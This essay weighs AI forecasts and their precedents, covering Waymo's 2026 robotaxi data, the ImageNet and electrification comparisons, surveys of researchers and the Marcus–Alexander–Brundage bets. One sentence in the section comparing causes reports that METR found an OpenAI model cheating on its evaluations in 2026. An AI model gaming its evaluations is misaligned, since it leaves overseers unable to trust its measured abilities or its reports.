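By September 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was running driverless cars in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

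The best figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. From July to September its cars drove 33.3 million miles and had 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data. These collisions include even the lightest contact, so the rate isn't comparable with human accident rates based on police reports.

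Skeptics can use the same figures, since nearly half of those miles had no passenger on board. Waymo had also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months earlier in the year. The cars still have Brooks's person in the loop. Staff at a remote center helped them 161,824 times in the quarter, or once every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

But one remote worker can look after many cars. If each request took two minutes and the cars averaged 20 miles an hour (both figures are invented), the staff spent about 5,400 hours helping with 1.7 million hours of driving, or about one three-hundredth of the time. Needing that little human help is no great obstacle to a business.

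The essay's prediction has proved wrong in the areas Waymo serves. The carmakers' promises failed too, since a taxi service that arrived years late and only in selected cities is much less than a car that can drive anywhere.

### What the optimists compared it to

Image recognition was the most encouraging case for optimists. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network with many layers failed on 15.3 percent of photographs, while the best rival system failed on 26.2 percent. By 2015 larger networks had reduced the error rate to 3.6 percent, below the 5.1 percent error rate of a person who had practiced the test.

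Speech recognition had improved slowly for a decade before researchers began using the same kind of network for it. On a standard set of recorded telephone calls, Microsoft researchers cut the share of wrong words from 23.6 to 16.1 percent in 2011, and to 5.1 percent in 2017, about the level of professional transcribers.

Both technologies moved from the laboratory into phones, cars and photo libraries. Developers could adapt them to new tasks by supplying examples, without writing new rules. Optimists saw the same kind of improvement in GPT-3. But a system could do well at a task without replacing the people whose job included it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had built the winning ImageNet network, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later.

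Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from such cases in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that when researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that can use more computing power does better. His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision, and the two general methods that repeatedly succeed are search and learning. The lesson is bitter for researchers because their special knowledge matters less than they hoped.

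ELIZA, early translation, SHRDLU and expert systems all fit this rule, so much of the skeptics' history is also evidence for Sutton. His rule predicts which kind of method will win, but not how far that method will go or how soon. Self-driving cars used learning and enormous computing power, and were still late. Language models don't fit the rule perfectly either. In a 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that they were the right example, because they learn from what people have written instead of from their own experience.

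Another complaint was that GPT-3 had been on sale for two years and had changed little, but electricity had also taken decades to change factories. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1919. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in cheap single-story buildings, and productivity rose rapidly in the 1920s.

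In 1990 the economist Paul David used the history of electric motors in factories to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. That history is a good reason not to judge a technology by its first uses. The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker, because electric motors already worked dependably in 1900 and the factories had to change. GPT-3 was undependable, so reorganizing an office around it in 2021 would have been a mistake.

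### Cause by cause

A precedent is informative only if whatever stopped the earlier technology also applies to the new one. The table compares the cases by four such causes.

| Case | Knowledge written by hand | Closed toy domain | Rare errors are costly | No gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Translation, 1954–1966 | Yes | In the 1954 demonstration | Sometimes | Mostly |
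| SHRDLU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert systems | Yes | No, but narrow | In some uses | Yes |
| Watson in medicine | Partly | In the quiz | Yes | Little usable data |
| Self-driving cars after 2015 | Partly | In early tests on easy roads | Yes | No, but gains were slow |
| Speech and image recognition | No | No | In some uses | No |
| Language models in 2022 | No | No | In many uses | No |
| Language models in late 2026 | No | No | Where nobody can catch or undo them | No |

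ELIZA and SHRDLU were poor precedents for GPT-3 even in 2022. Nobody had written GPT-3's knowledge by hand, its training text covered nearly every subject, and the scaling laws showed steady improvement with more data. Watson and self-driving cars were much better precedents, because both had learned from data and both made errors that their users could not tolerate, as a language model does when it invents a court case.

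The fourth cause could have become a problem later, because the supply of good text is limited. Reinforcement learning let developers also train models on the models' own attempts, but this provides much more data for mathematics and programming than for fields such as management, where no program can check whether a reorganization was wise. If improvement from data stalls, it will probably be in work that programs can't check.

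Errors with serious consequences are the cause that clearly still applies, though much less to programming than to driving. Waymo responded by limiting where its cars drive, keeping people available to help, and expanding slowly. Companies can limit agents in a similar way, for example by letting them draft payments but not send them. This is close to Brooks's prediction that dependable applications would need strict limits, and Waymo's growth suggests that a limited system can still be a large business.

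None of the earlier cases prepared anyone for a system that cheats on its evaluations, as METR found one of OpenAI's models doing in 2026. The mistakes ELIZA and Watson made did not involve cheating.

### Counting precedents

Brooks's list of about 25 overhyped ideas is long enough to calculate with. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that something will happen next time if it has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials:

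$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

None of the 25 ideas led directly to human-level intelligence, so the rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 27, or about 4 percent. But Brooks also says that almost every idea on the list had a lasting effect. If "almost every" means 23 of the 25, the next idea's chance of having a lasting effect is 24 in 27, or about 89 percent. The list is therefore strong evidence against the claim that human-level AI was imminent in 2023, and for the claim that language models would matter.

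Even these figures depend on who chose the cases. Brooks listed ideas that had attracted exaggerated hopes, so his list omits successes that nobody had hyped. Optimists who cite electricity select in the opposite way. They know about its forty-year delay because it eventually succeeded, and few people write histories of inventions that failed after forty years. The cases are also not independent, because neural networks appear on Brooks's list three times, as do self-driving cars, under 1987, 1997 and 2007.

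Someone who counted failures would have grown more confident with each missed date that driverless cars would never work, and would have been most confident just before they did work. Counting failures also doesn't help people notice when a cause of failure has disappeared, as it did when translation systems stopped relying on hand-written rules. In 2022 it was more useful to ask why a precedent had failed. The reasons Watson and driverless cars had failed were grounds to expect delay in medicine, law and driving, but not in programming, where a failed attempt does little harm and a test can detect it.

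## What experts believed, forecast and bet

Few people could judge for themselves whether GPT-3 was more like Watson or the electric motor, so expert opinion carried weight. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from, in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about 30 statements, then estimated what share of their colleagues would agree.

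### Seventeen percent, and a guess of 47

One statement was that, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem or application" in the field. Only 17 percent agreed, but the average guess was that 47 percent would. No other statement had such a large gap between actual and predicted agreement.

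Part of the gap may come from how Michael and colleagues collected the guesses. Respondents chose one of five bands, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the researchers counted each band as its midpoint. Someone with no idea would probably choose the middle band, which pulls the average toward 50. But respondents did overestimate their colleagues' enthusiasm for scale, because they also underestimated support for the opposite view, which this effect can't explain. Half of them thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, and 51 percent thought that some would require built-in assumptions designed by experts. The average guess for each view was at least 12 points too low, which put it further from 50 than the actual figure.

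The statement about scaling was also very strong, since a single important exception would make it false. Someone could reject it and still expect larger models to do most office work. More respondents accepted weaker statements. Recent large models were significant steps toward AGI according to 57 percent. On whether a model could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, 51 percent said yes for a model trained only on text, and 67 percent for one that also had images or other data. These answers fit a group that doubted the text-only claim and leaned toward the component claim.

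The 327 respondents were about 5 percent of those eligible. Americans made up 58 percent of them, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association. In the United States, 61 percent of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe, so the overall figure of 51 percent would probably have been lower in a more representative sample.

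### When would machines match people?

In other surveys, researchers gave dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third in a series by the research group AI Impacts, which asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of this.

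| Survey | Year |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 |

The 2019 figure comes from a separate survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which used a slightly looser definition, "every or almost every task". The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues had also widened their survey from two publication venues to six, but found this made no notable difference to opinion.

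The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents a set of years and asked how likely human-level machines were by each one. They gave the others a set of probabilities and asked for years. The 50 percent point was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 with the second. They asked another group when machines could fully take over every occupation, and that group's 50 percent date was 2116. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the two answers are almost 70 years apart. About 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, but even a full response would not have removed these differences.

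The survey's forecasts for particular tasks are easier to grade. Respondents thought AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. They expected it to be able to wire a new house ten years sooner than that. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem after three years. A forecast of 27 years doesn't rule that out, but if the chance was the same every year, the chance of success within three years was only

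$$1-2^{-3/27}\approx 7\%$$

Respondents also named occupations they expected to be among the last that machines could fully take over. Computer and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, compared with 49 for management. AI went on to advance fastest in programming and mathematics, because programs can check the answers. AI researchers seem to have misjudged the work they knew best, perhaps because they assumed that what is hard for people would also be hard for machines.

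In 2025 most researchers still doubted that scale would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025) published a panel report on the future of the field with a survey of 475 people, 67 percent of whom worked in universities and 19 percent in companies. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches to AI.

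In the two surveys, 83 percent of respondents in 2022 and 76 percent in 2025 answered against scaling, but the results are not directly comparable because the questions differed, and so did the methods that counted as current. In 2022 those were mostly larger text predictors. By March 2025 they included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The 76 percent were not predicting that progress would stall. Researchers can be right every few years that current methods will not be enough, while progress continues because developers keep adding methods.

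### Chalmers and Pinker

Surveys record opinions but not the reasons behind them. Two well-known thinkers explained their reasons, and they disagreed. *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020) collected short essays by nine philosophers, including David Chalmers of New York University. Chalmers thought GPT-3 contained no major new technology, and he considered its training "mindless" because it only analyzed the statistics of language. But he argued that doing this really well takes some of the capacities of general intelligence, and he saw glimmers of them in GPT-3.

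One of his examples was a letter puzzle he knew from graduate school: if "abc" changes to "abd", what should "iijjkk" change to? Melanie Mitchell, a fellow student in Douglas Hofstadter's laboratory, had spent years writing a program called Copycat to solve such puzzles. When she tried them on GPT-3, it gave reasonable answers, such as "iijjll". GPT-3 did worse than Copycat, but nobody had designed it for the task.

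Chalmers concluded that GPT-3 suggested "a potential mindless path" to AGI. He expected language models to have limits, for example in perception and action, but thought developers might overcome them by coupling the models to other mechanisms. He also suggested that GPT-3, which had no goals, might become an engine inside many different agents. This is the component claim, and it describes the agents of 2026 well. He thought human-level AGI was "probably decades away".

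The psychologist Steven Pinker took the skeptical side in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He thought the human mind did not work like GPT-3, partly because GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk quite well after three years. He also thought the question of whether larger models would lead to AGI was badly posed, because intelligence always means using information to reach a particular goal in a particular environment. He said GPT-3 was superb at continuing text, but people use language to express their intentions. He gave this as the reason nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show off what it could do.

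Pinker's remark about use was an exaggeration even then, since OpenAI's customers were already asking for new text more often than anything else. Within a year, lawyers had submitted a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, which refutes the claim that nobody would use such a system for legal work but supports Pinker's doubt that they should. His argument about children still stands, because a machine's success at mathematics doesn't show how a three-year-old learns to talk.

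Pinker's argument about general intelligence is harder to grade, because if the concept is meaningless, no system could count as an example of it. But he also inferred from it that engineers would build better and better gadgets for separate purposes, and asked who would care whether the best driving system was also a good babysitter. Language models have developed differently, and the same model can now write software, prove theorems and suggest recipes. Chalmers, who saw a hint of generality, was more accurate on this point, although he risked little by calling the path only "potential".

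### A forecast that was wrong in a year

Neither man gave a score and a date that somebody could check. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to give both for tests including MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The best models at the time solved about 7 percent of the MATH problems, while a PhD student solved about 75 percent.

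| Test | 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 7% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

*AI's bewildering rate of change* includes the MATH forecast but wrongly attributes it to researchers. The forecasters gave ranges as well as single figures, and both results fell in the far tails of those ranges. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, said that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted.

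Steinhardt had originally thought the forecasters too bold, because they also predicted 52 percent on MATH by 2025. A Google model reached such a score three years early. Google had trained it further on mathematical writing, and had it write out many solutions to each problem and choose the most common answer. Forecasting the score therefore required predicting what techniques people would add, as well as the effect of making models larger.

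In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast results for the following June. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to a score that low or lower, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. Both were well within the range he expected, which suggests that people can adjust quickly after a surprise, though two results are too few to prove anyone a good forecaster. Longer-range forecasts didn't benefit from this adjustment. In 2021 the expectation for MATH was about 80 percent in 2028, but OpenAI's o1 scored about 95 percent in September 2024.

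Steinhardt's contest settled the question of how fast scores would rise on two exams. Marcus and Alexander were arguing about whether exam scores meant anything, and they tried to resolve that dispute with bets.

### The bets and their terms

| Bet or offer | Terms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Vitor, June 2022 | By June 1, 2025, an image generator can draw complicated scenes from a description | Alexander announced in July 2025 that he had won |
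| Marcus to Alexander, June 2022 | After a day with GPT-4, Marcus and Davis will have found many failures of reasoning | Declined |
| Marcus to Elon Musk, 2022 | No AGI by 2029; $100,000, later $500,000 | Never agreed |
| Marcus to Musk, April 2024 | No AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025; $1 million, later $10 million | Never agreed |
| Marcus and Miles Brundage, December 30, 2024 | AI can do 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |

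Alexander's bet grew out of his attempt in 2022 to design stained glass with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He found that it mixed up the parts of a scene, and he expected a slightly better language model to solve most of the problem. According to *My Bet*, a reader called Vitor objected that the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them "seems AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

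They agreed to give the best generator available in June 2025 a fixed list of five prompts, with ten tries at each. One prompt, quoted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, was for a stained-glass scene of a woman in a library with, on her shoulder, a raven holding a key. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. The rule was lenient, because a generator that got such a scene right only one time in five would have an 89 percent chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries.

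Marcus offered Alexander a bet on GPT-4, assuming it would have basically the same design as GPT-3, with more data. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win. Since both predicted the same result, it couldn't show which of them was right about anything else.

### Why a won bet may settle little

If drawing the raven correctly required general intelligence, as Vitor thought, then image generators had it by 2025. Hardly anyone drew that conclusion. It was easier to decide that the task had never required so much. A calculation with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance that such systems have a real model of the world. The skeptic expects systems with one to pass the picture test 90 percent of the time, and systems without one to pass 5 percent of the time. When a system passes, the skeptic's 10 percent should rise to

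$$\frac{0.10\times0.90}{0.10\times0.90+0.90\times0.05}\approx 67\%$$

But if the skeptic decides after losing the bet that a system without a world model had a 60 percent chance of passing, their probability that this system has one rises only from 10 to 14 percent.

This move is sometimes justified. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. The program that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess, so people were right to conclude that chess was a poor test. The move becomes a problem when someone makes it after every test, because then no result could change their mind.

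When he made the bet in 2022, Alexander wrote that Marcus might still be right that GPT models were at least one scientific revolution away from true intelligence. He pointed out that a programmer could stop ELIZA from saying "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation without making it intelligent. Alexander (2025) later argued in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that matching patterns deeply enough amounts to a kind of understanding. Marcus replied that his main claim in 2022, that scaling up training data would not solve hallucination and reasoning, still seemed true.

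Aaronson had asked Marcus to name a task that even GPT-10 would do badly if developers added no new ideas, so that the prediction would be harder to explain away. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus chose understanding novels and films. He would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was only a bigger GPT-3 could follow them, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives, and tell people when to laugh. This clearly answered Aaronson's question, but developers have added so much since GPT-3 that nobody is likely to build the system needed to test the prediction.

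Alexander had also published predictions about how AGI would eventually arrive, and Marcus accepted two of them as bets. They gave these probabilities:

| Before AGI, the field will need | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Some paradigm shift | 60% | 90% |
| A shift to combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules | 34% | 80% |

Even if everybody agreed that AGI had arrived, both men might claim to have won. Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if the language model became one component of a larger system that could store and retrieve facts in a memory. Alexander did not count additions, such as sensors or room for longer inputs, that merely let a model do more than handle short texts. An agent that keeps notes in files and sends its proofs to a checking program could reasonably be counted as a paradigm shift or not. Marcus noticed a similar problem with another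 of Alexander's predictions, that AGI would be a "descendant" of GPT-3's kind of deep learning, because a system that was half language model and half symbolic reasoning would descend from both.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, dealt with part of this problem in their bet by agreeing in advance that success on eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists four tasks that ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film and learning an unfamiliar video game. Two others, writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require expert ability. The last four are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating published mathematical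 proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning, $p$, satisfies

$$2{,}000\,p > 20{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{10}{11}\approx 91\%$$

Other people were much less confident. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 17 percent chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

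A win for Brundage would be more informative than a loss. Even if AI manages every other task on the list, he still needs it to produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery worthy of a major prize. Marcus has already agreed on what a win would mean, but if Brundage lost because no machine could write a Pulitzer-caliber book, that would be weak evidence about whether AI is as general as an ordinary person, who can't write one either.

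In September 2026, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Marcus is one of the bettors, and his count may be too low under the terms he signed. The judges have to decide which tasks AI could do at modest cost, including any that nobody has yet tried it on. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came with a proof that a computer could check, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra did well in small game worlds it had not seen before. Neither result exactly matches a task on the list, but each is close to one. The bet has almost thirteen months left.

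Musk never accepted any of Marcus's offers to bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the first offer fivefold in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus made the 2024 offer, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, in response to Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. At the end of August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus has a good point about forecasts whose dates keep moving. Musk's silence is weak evidence that he privately doubts his forecasts, though, because even $10 million means little to someone so rich.

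### Who changed their mind

In 2023, the date by which AI researchers as a group expected human-level machines moved 13 years closer. Individuals more often gave up only part of a view. Pinker admitted that models like GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a large network could do, but he kept his conclusion about AGI. nostalgebraist admitted having been wrong to think that nobody would prompt a model for practical work. Hofstadter, who had long dismissed such programs as shallow, went furthest, saying in 2023 that language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs about the mind.

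Marcus and LeCun still hold that scale alone is not enough. Marcus said in 2022 that they were "in complete agreement" on this. Alexander has moved somewhat closer to them. In his 2025 post, he suggested that further progress with very complicated prompts may depend on better planning and agency. One reader told Marcus that he and Alexander seemed mostly to agree, and differed mainly in whether they stressed how far scaling had come or how much else AI would need.
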